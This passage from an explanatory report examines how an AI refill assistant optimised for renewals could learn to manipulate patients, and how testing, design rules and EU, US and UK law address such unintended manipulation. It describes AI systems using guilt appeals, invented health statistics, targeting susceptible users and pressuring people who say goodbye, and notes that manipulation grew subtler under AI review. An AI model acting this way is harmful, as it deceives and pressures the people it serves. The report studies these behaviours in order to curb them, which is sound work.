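A cheaper check uses patient records instead of patients. Testers copy a few hundred records, change one fact in each copy, such as whether the patient lives alone, and compare what the assistant writes for the original and the altered copy. This would catch targeting that standard benchmarks miss, but not targeting based on clues that the testers didn't think to change, such as the favourite colours in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

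#### Endorsement after an explanation

The pharmacy could also show patients the message they received, explain that software chose it because it produced more renewals, and ask whether they still want the medicine. Anyone who says no should be able to cancel for free. Patients who got the fixed reminder need a similar explanation and the same question, since some people will regret a purchase whichever message they received. In the invented results, 21 more patients per thousand wanted to cancel after the assistant's messages than after the reminder.

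This test would catch decisions that depended on not knowing something. A patient who renewed because of the invented statistic can reconsider once she learns it was false. The test would miss patients who still endorse the choice because they still feel guilty, and those who defend a decision simply because they made it. People who are ashamed may not answer at all. An explanation that begins "We may have manipulated you" will also produce more regret than one that begins "We chose the reminder that worked best".

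A pharmacy that finds more unsuitable or regretted renewals still has to read its AI assistant's messages to find out why. Patients may have felt pressured, or the assistant may only have reminded them of a prescription their doctor had forgotten to cancel.

### Safeguards in the design

If the trial reveals a problem, the most direct remedy is to change the metric. The pharmacy could subtract a penalty for each unsuitable renewal:

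score = suitable renewals − penalty × unsuitable renewals

Per 1,000 patients, the fixed reminder produced 679 suitable renewals and 21 unsuitable ones, while the assistant produced 694 and 36. The assistant added 15 of each, so a pharmacist who thinks an unsuitable renewal does more harm than a suitable one does good (a penalty greater than one) would choose the reminder.

There is some evidence that rewarding different behaviour in training can help. In the experiments on conflicts between companies and customers, training for honesty reduced deception. But a better metric takes more time and money, because somebody has to judge whether each renewal is suitable, and it can still reward manipulation. If the pharmacy identifies unsuitable renewals from what patients tell the assistant, the assistant can improve its score by steering them away from the subject of side effects.

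Limiting personalisation makes it harder for the assistant to single out susceptible patients. The pharmacy could tell it only the patient's medicine, the renewal date and any goal the patient has offered for this purpose. It is unclear how much less persuasive this would make the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. The protection is also incomplete, because the chatbots trained on simulated approval could recognise susceptible users from their replies alone. An assistant that knows less about a patient may also fail to notice that her medicine no longer suits her.

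A ban on pressuring patients to stay or reconsider is easier to specify and test. When a patient declines or says goodbye, the assistant acknowledges this in one sentence, without asking a question or hinting at something more to come. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues provide some support for this rule. Testers can check compliance by sending the assistant a few hundred farewells and reading its replies.

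The rule has to cover buttons as well as words. Joshi and colleagues describe a ChatGPT notice that suggests taking a break after a long session. The button to keep chatting is large and black, while the other option is plain text that reads "This was helpful" and doesn't mention ending the chat. Pressure can also move earlier in the conversation. Some chatbots end their answers by hinting at something interesting they will reveal if the user asks, which makes people less likely to say goodbye.

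Pre-approved messages prevent invented statistics, provided that the approver checks the facts. But the system that chooses between them can still learn to exploit people, for example by sending an otherwise acceptable message about loved ones to people who have just lost someone, or by sending every message late at night. Pre-approved messages also make the assistant less responsive, which was a disadvantage of the templates in Hofer and colleagues' exercise study. A reasonable compromise is to fix the wording of warnings, consent requests and goodbyes, and let the model write the rest.

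Human reviewers can catch some of the remaining manipulation. Random samples contain few of the messages sent to a small group, so reviewers should also read the messages that raised renewals most, together with the facts about the patients who received them. Besides medical accuracy, they could check the messages against the six principles for health nudges. Reviewers will still disagree about borderline messages, as the researchers in the DISARM study did. Automated review can't simply replace human review, because vetoes by an AI model during training sometimes made a chatbot's manipulation subtler.

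Reviewers also need the power to stop a launch, since OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

An independent auditor has less reason to explain away bad results. Outsiders can learn a lot without a company's help, as the audit of companion apps' farewells showed. But they see only the finished product, and Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that shape commercial chatbots. An auditor of the refill assistant would need those instructions, the scoring rule, the results of past A/B tests (including the versions that lost), and permission to run the three-group trial. Without this access, the auditor might find a guilt appeal but couldn't tell whether it was a rare accident or the result of months of selection.

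### What developers say about engagement

The rules that some AI developers publish for their models could limit what a deployer's system learns to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that the company intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Meta, by contrast, names increasing engagement as the goal in its report on its AI characters. OpenAI's wording doesn't rule out optimising for time that benefits users, so somebody has to decide which time does.

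OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its public description of how its models should behave, prohibits the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or other model providers as a goal of its own. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should answer that the free plan may be enough.

The prohibition doesn't cover the deployer's revenue. In another example, a shop instructs the model to steer customers towards its own products without disparaging competitors, and the model is supposed to comply. That is ordinary selling, but it means a pharmacy could probably instruct the model to encourage renewals. A promise about how OpenAI trains its models also doesn't prevent a pharmacy from choosing its messages solely by how many renewals they produce.

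OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A guilt appeal that gets a tired patient to renew weakens that ability.

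Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage that resembles the endorsement test. Under this passage, the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, but should not treat its prediction as a decision they have already made. For the refill assistant, this would mean asking a hesitant patient about her reasons without assuming she will later be grateful for the pressure.

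Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He contrasts its rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A deployer still needs to test a model trained under either approach. Good character might help a model in situations that no rule anticipates, but training on renewals could weaken that character, just as training on approval overcame the safety training of smaller models.

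Models can at least be tested against their developers' published principles. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. It has also released tests that measure how well its models comply.

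### Why a firm might not look

Testing costs money, and acting on the result may cost more. In the invented trial, pharmacists would have to review about 5,300 renewals from the two groups that received messages. At five minutes each, this would take roughly 440 hours, or $26,500 at $60 an hour. Suppose the pharmacy has 100,000 patients due to renew each month and earns $4 per renewal. The assistant's extra 30 renewals per thousand patients would then earn it $12,000 a month. A manager who cared only about profit would have little reason to fund a review that could lead the pharmacy to give up that income.

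The manager may also prefer not to know, because once the trial reveals the guilt appeals, the pharmacy must either act or knowingly tolerate them. The product team also has reason to hesitate, because its bonuses and reputation may depend on the renewal figures. This can happen without bad intentions, since people rarely look hard for problems in a project that appears to be succeeding.

Competition adds to the pressure. If one pharmacy drops its most effective messages and its rivals don't, it loses sales, at least until patients notice the difference. They may never notice, since many participants in the experiments on hidden influence rated manipulative chatbots as helpful.

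Some firms will still have a commercial reason to test. The trial might show that the fixed reminder produces nearly as many renewals as the assistant. The assistant's additional renewals bring in only 12 cents per patient, so if running it costs over 12 cents more per patient than sending the reminder, the pharmacy would make more money by switching the assistant off. The trial could also show that patients who felt pressured later move to another pharmacy, which would not show up in a test lasting a week or two.

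Outside pressure could persuade the others. Published comparisons like DarkBench would let hospitals and pharmacies choose providers partly by how much their models manipulate people. An industry-wide testing requirement would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful firm. Health insurers are especially well placed to demand evidence, because they pay for many of the unsuitable medicines and for treating the side effects. An insurer could make its contract with the pharmacy depend on the full results of the trial, including the unsuitable renewals and the patients who wanted to cancel. Adherence figures alone would make the refill assistant look better than the pharmacist's reminder.

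## Legal liability where nobody meant to manipulate

An insurer could get that evidence through its contract, but patients and regulators have to rely on the law. A pharmacy accused of manipulating people will probably first say that nobody there meant to, which is no defence under most consumer law. The EU's AI Act is less clear, because it bans "purposefully manipulative" techniques but also covers effects that nobody intended.

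### The elements of Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of AI practices outright. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, applies only if all of these elements are present:

- Technique: the AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
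- Objective or effect: the techniques have the aim, or simply the effect, of distorting behaviour.
- Material distortion: the change in behaviour is substantial.
- Impaired decision: people become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- Significant harm: the decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

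There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. A regulator must show the same distortion and harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The article protects only people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines count extreme poverty and heavy debt as such situations, but not loneliness, because anyone can be lonely.

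### How the guidelines deal with "purposefully"

Two parts of Article 5(1)(a) seem to conflict, because "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, while "or the effect" suggests that it isn't. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to change behaviour. During the negotiations, lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and then unintended effects.

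The European Commission's guidelines resolve the conflict by assessing the purpose of the technique rather than anyone's intentions. A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to. The guidelines explicitly apply the ban to systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system might learn to do so from manipulative examples in its training data (the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this) or because manipulation earns it better feedback. The objective of distorting behaviour can likewise belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself.

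Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, but only if the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm. In practice, this makes the standard close to negligence instead of intent, which fits the argument that an organisation can manipulate people through carelessness.

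This reading is sensible, since a ban that required a person to have planned the manipulation would miss most of what optimised systems do. But a court may reject it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines also say that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. A company could argue that "effect" refers only to the change in behaviour, so somebody must still have chosen the technique on purpose. The Act's preamble doesn't clearly rule this out, since it says that a company need not have intended significant harm but doesn't say the same about intending to manipulate.

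### Lawful persuasion and medical treatment

Article 5 does not ban persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as transparent influence that may appeal to emotions as well as reason, gives accurate information, explains the AI system's purpose, and lets people judge for themselves. Manipulation usually works covertly and exploits psychological weaknesses. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself, and complying with data protection and consumer law counts in a company's favour.

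Few commercial messages would fully meet this description, because hardly any explain the objectives of the system that wrote them. But a message that falls short of ideal persuasion is still legal unless all the elements of the ban are present.

The Act also allows some uses in medical treatment. For example, a therapist may use AI with subliminal techniques to treat a mental illness if the treatment follows medical standards and the patient has explicitly consented. In another of the guidelines' examples, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The users feel some stress and discomfort, but the long-term benefits to their health outweigh this, so the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm.

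The pharmacy would no doubt compare the refill assistant to that chatbot, since both make people uncomfortable for the sake of their health. The comparison is good only for patients who need their tablets. Also, the chatbot in the smoking example has no hidden aim beyond healthy habits, whereas the pharmacy earns money on each renewal. The pharmacy could not rely on the allowance for treatment with consent either, because patients agreed to reminders, not to being made to feel guilty.

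### Article 5 applied to the refill assistant

Suppose that the pharmacy also operates in the EU, and that a regulator there objects to the guilt appeal and the invented statistic.

| Element | Guilt appeal | Invented statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably present, because the A/B test selected it and nobody checked for pressure | Probably present, because it is false and concerns health |
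| Objective or effect | Present, because it raises renewals | Present, because patients renew when they believe it |
| Material distortion | Doubtful for most patients, likely for susceptible ones | Likely for patients who believe it |
| Impaired decision | Doubtful for most patients, likely for susceptible ones | Present for patients who believe it |
| Significant harm | Usually absent | Usually absent |

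The pharmacy might say that the statistic was an ordinary AI error. Under the guidelines, a system that occasionally invents facts might not be using deceptive techniques if its users know its limits and it has safeguards. However, this exception covers systems that are not used in sensitive contexts, such as health.

Distortion is harder to show if only a few patients are susceptible, because regulators should normally consider the average member of the affected group. If 20 patients in 1,000 give in to guilt and the rest find it off-putting, the average patient's behaviour is not distorted. When a system closely tailors its manipulation, the guidelines let regulators consider particular individuals instead, so the claim would depend on showing that the assistant had targeted those patients individually.

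The claim would most likely fail because the law requires significant harm. An evening of guilt and the price of an unnecessary packet of tablets are too minor, and a patient whom the message saves from a stroke is better off. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. Results like those in the invented trial would make a stronger case. The assistant produced 15 more unsuitable renewals per 1,000 patients than a plain reminder, or 1,500 a month for a pharmacy with 100,000 patients due to renew. If one in 500 of these put somebody in hospital, the assistant would cause three admissions a month, and a regulator could fairly call that significant harm.

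But the regulator would know this only if someone had run the trial. A pharmacy that never checks has a weaker excuse under the guidelines because it took no precautions, but its failure to check also makes the harm much harder to prove.

Article 5(1)(b) would protect only some patients. Many people with long-term prescriptions are old or disabled, but the assistant may have learned to pick out those who live alone, and the article does not cover loneliness. The guidelines are also more lenient here. Under them, a system that disadvantages poor people through accidental bias does not automatically exploit them, unless the company knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it. That comes close to requiring knowledge, which fits awkwardly with a ban that is supposed to apply regardless of intent.

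### Rules with lower thresholds

BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumers' organisation, refers to the AI Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependency. Consumer law has fewer hurdles:

| Rule | Basic test | Whether intent matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A misleading, aggressive or unprofessional practice is likely to change a consumer's decision | No. Authorities can act without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss |
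| Article 25 of the EU Digital Services Act | An online platform's design deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their free and informed decisions | No. The Act covers designs that do this "on purpose or in effect" |
| US deception test | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice | No |
| US unfairness test | A practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | No |
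| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Much the same as under the EU directive | Not for civil enforcement, though some criminal liability depends on knowledge or recklessness |

#### EU unfair commercial practices law

The invented statistic would be the easiest to challenge, because it is false, concerns something important, and is likely to make patients renew. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including materially inaccurate claims about the danger to consumers' personal security if they don't buy. The pharmacy would probably lose even if a court decided that a stroke is not a matter of personal security.

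The guilt appeal would have to count as aggressive. A practice can be aggressive through undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A pharmacy that holds patients' medical records arguably has such power, but it is less clear whether one text message is enough pressure. The blacklist includes one kind of guilt appeal, telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale, but it doesn't include warning them about letting their family down.

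A court must consider timing, among other things, so even the true reminder at half past ten at night could count against the pharmacy if it were part of a pattern. The trader's knowledge matters in one respect, because exploiting a serious misfortune counts towards aggression if the trader is aware of the misfortune. If a late-night chatbot conversation reveals that a patient's husband has died, and no employee reads it, it is unclear whether the pharmacy is aware of the death.

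The directive's usual test, like the AI Act's, is how a practice affects the average consumer. The test is instead how it affects an identifiable group if age, infirmity or credulity makes that group especially vulnerable to the practice and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. A firm can therefore lose a case because of what it should have known about a minority of its customers.

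#### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act would probably not affect the refill assistant. The article applies to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, which store content for their users and spread it to the public. A pharmacy that texts its own patients isn't a platform, though a companion app on which users publish their own characters might be. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices already covered by unfair commercial practices law or data protection law.

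#### The FTC's two tests

In the United States, the FTC would also find the invented hospital statistic easier to challenge than the guilt appeal. The statistic meets the deception test whether or not anyone at the pharmacy knew about it, but the guilt appeal contains no false claim, so the FTC would have to show that it was unfair.

Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, and the pharmacy's 1,500 unsuitable renewals fit that description. However, under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. The pharmacy could also argue that patients can avoid the injury by ignoring the message. The FTC could reply that people can't reasonably avoid an influence they underestimate, but it would need evidence about how patients respond.

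A company's knowledge can still affect the penalties it faces. For example, civil penalties under the law on online subscriptions generally require that the company actually knew its conduct was unlawful, or that a court can fairly infer this from the circumstances. This is one reason the warnings from Amazon's own staff mattered in the Prime case.

#### UK law

Britain's new consumer law has applied since April 2025 and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. It recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. A recently bereaved or lonely user therefore has a better claim to special protection under this law than under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

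### Duties aimed at design

All of these rules apply after a company has built something that may mislead or pressure people, but lawmakers have also begun to restrict what companies may build. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), researchers at the European Parliament, noted in May that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. By the end of the year, the EU had two relevant proposals.

#### The KIDS Act and emotional dependence

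The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, is meant to protect children online. For AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, Article 14 would ban features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, it would also stop chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations, except for safety. Providers would have to assess these risks before launch, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them. The duties would apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

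The wording "likely to create" makes intent irrelevant, but likelihood is still hard to prove. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) points out that each message from a companion may be harmless even when months of them make a child dependent. A companion is also useful because it comforts a lonely teenager, so a rule has to distinguish attachment from dependency. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks and thousands of adults to detect a pattern that warmth produced in about one person in 23, so a small company testing a chatbot on children before launch could easily miss a similar effect.

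Roeingh also observes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the very behaviour it bans. A provider that keeps rewarding its model for long conversations would have to catch each new form of clingy behaviour as it appears. Without memory of earlier conversations, a chatbot may miss a warning sign, so the proposal makes an exception to its memory ban for safety.

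New York has already passed a similar law. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18, including simulated emotions and flattery.

#### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the long-planned Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add nearly twenty fairly specific duties for digital businesses. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions when that piece appeared.

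The EU proposal would ban deceptive patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out, and an accompanying reform would allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for cross-border abuses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Specific bans suit unintended manipulation well because a regulator can check whether a page written by a language model contains a false scarcity message without having to prove that anyone intended it. But such bans cover only tactics that people have already noticed, and an optimised system may find others.

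The proposal would also give users an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the plan but argues that it still leaves too much to users. An off switch shares some of disclosure's weaknesses, because people who don't notice a problem have no reason to use it.

#### China's draft rules

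The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft bars providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them addicted. It also requires an easy way to leave emotional companion services and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

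The ban on certain design goals raises the problem of intent again, since a company can truthfully say it only wanted people to enjoy its app. The duty to let users leave is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can repeat the farewell test that De Freitas and colleagues ran.

#### Medical device rules

A health chatbot may also fall under the EU's rules on medical devices, which require evidence of safety before a product goes on sale. Whether they apply depends on the product's intended purpose, as the manufacturer declares it and regulators assess it. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that general health information will probably stay outside the rules, while advice tailored to a patient may bring a chatbot within them. AI in the higher classes of medical device also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for such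 systems.

This could discourage the pharmacy from using an assistant that asks why a patient has stopped and advises her about side effects. Such an assistant is more likely to reveal that she shouldn't renew, but it is also more likely to count as a medical device. An assistant that only repeats "Renew now" has a good chance of avoiding the medical device rules.

### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

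Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, offer a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on somebody's state of mind. An American politician who sues for libel, for instance, must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. If an AI program writes the libel and has no state of mind, the company behind it might escape liability.

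Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should treat AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions. It should then judge them by objective standards, and it already has two kinds. It can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can ignore intention and require reasonable care, or even impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. In each case the people and companies who design and use the program are responsible, so a company can't lower its legal duties by replacing an employee with software.

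For the pharmacy, reasonable care is the most natural standard. American judges sometimes explain it with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, under which somebody is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

The trial of the refill assistant would cost about $26,500. Suppose each of the 1,500 extra unsuitable renewals a month does $20 of harm, for a monthly total of $30,000. If the pharmacy thought beforehand that there was a one in ten chance of such a problem, the expected harm would be $3,000 a month. The trial would then be worth its cost if the pharmacy planned to use the assistant for at least nine months. This calculation doesn't depend on what the product team or the chatbot intended.

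#### Overdeterrence

Objective standards can make companies too cautious. Strict liability carries the greatest risk of this, because a company pays for the harm it does but receives little of the benefit. In the invented trial, the pharmacist's honest reminder brought in 100 more renewals per 1,000 patients than no message, which earned the pharmacy $400 at $4 each. Six of those renewals were unsuitable. If the pharmacy had to pay $100 for each of the six, it would lose a net $200 and stop sending reminders, and 94 patients who needed their medicine would go without it.

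Ayres and Balkin's approach could limit overcaution by requiring only reasonable care. A pharmacy that sent a plain reminder and looked into complaints would then not be liable. Some overcaution would remain, because companies can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable. Clear rules, such as a ban on pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, would reduce that uncertainty.

#### Vague harm

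Courts may struggle to arrive at a figure like the $20 in the calculation. They can put a price on unwanted tablets or a hospital stay, but not easily on a patient's shame or a teenager's dependence on an AI companion. Ayres and Balkin's main examples, libel and copyright, concern wrongs that the law had defined long before AI, whereas manipulation has no equally settled definition. If courts have to decide case by case how much guilt an AI may make people feel, similar companies may receive very different judgements.

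This is a good reason to build cases on countable outcomes, such as unsuitable renewals, unwanted subscriptions and failed attempts to leave. Those cases wouldn't cover the message whose invented statistic happened to save a patient's life, but deception rules can, because they don't require proof that the message injured anyone.

#### Proof of causation

Even with a clear harm, an individual patient may be unable to show that the AI caused it. In the trial, 36 patients per 1,000 renewed an unsuitable medicine after hearing from the assistant, compared with 21 after the plain reminder and 15 after no message. Take one of the 36 who became ill and sued. If the assistant didn't prevent any unsuitable renewals, the chance that she renewed because of it is:

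- compared with a plain reminder: (36 − 21) / 36, or 42%
- compared with no message: (36 − 15) / 36, or 58%

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. On this evidence, she would win if the court compared the assistant with no message at all, but lose if it compared the assistant with an honest reminder. The honest reminder is the fairer comparison, because the pharmacy did nothing wrong by reminding her. She could improve her chances with evidence about herself, such as a reply telling the assistant that she felt ashamed.

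This is less of a problem for a regulator, which can act on the harm to patients as a group. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will also help some individuals. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and lets courts presume a causal link when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for the price of tablets they didn't need.

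### How responsibility divides between provider and deployer

The provider made the language model and the pharmacy rewarded it for renewals, so each can blame the other. Article 5 of the AI Act applies to both companies. The European Commission expects each to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its control over the system.

Providers must build in safeguards against harmful behaviour that they can reasonably foresee, tell customers how to use the system properly, and exclude banned uses in their contracts. If a provider learns that a customer is misusing the system, it should act. Deployers must not use a system in a banned way, whatever the contract says, and must not bypass its safeguards. Individual employees who follow the company's procedures don't count as deployers, so responsibility stays with the organisation.

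On these principles, the pharmacy bears most of the responsibility for the guilt appeals. It chose the metric, ran the A/B tests and could read the winning messages, and the model's original provider controlled none of these. The pharmacy may also count as a provider in law, as it may under the disclosure rules. The original provider's share would grow if its model readily produced guilt appeals before any retraining, or if it had sold the pharmacy a ready-made system for maximising renewals.

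In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. It held Air Canada liable, even though nobody there had meant to mislead him, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure that its chatbot was accurate.

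A Florida case tested how far responsibility extends up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to an AI companion on Character.AI's app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims that the app's design was defective to go ahead. She also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly supplying a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

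### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had more success with older and simpler rules than with rules like Article 5. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its blue checkmark misled users about which accounts it had verified. Early in 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive features, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, as Galissaire reports. In the United States, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and make money from engagement, as part of an inquiry that did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

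Regulators could examine the features in the X and TikTok cases directly because people had chosen them. A case from Italy comes closer to unintended manipulation. The country's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek under unfair commercial practices law for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts, which nobody had designed it to do. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

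A warning is a much easier remedy to agree on than a change of metric. To act against the refill assistant, a regulator would need the same access to the pharmacy's records as an independent auditor, and someone who could work out from them what the assistant had learned to do, and to which patients.
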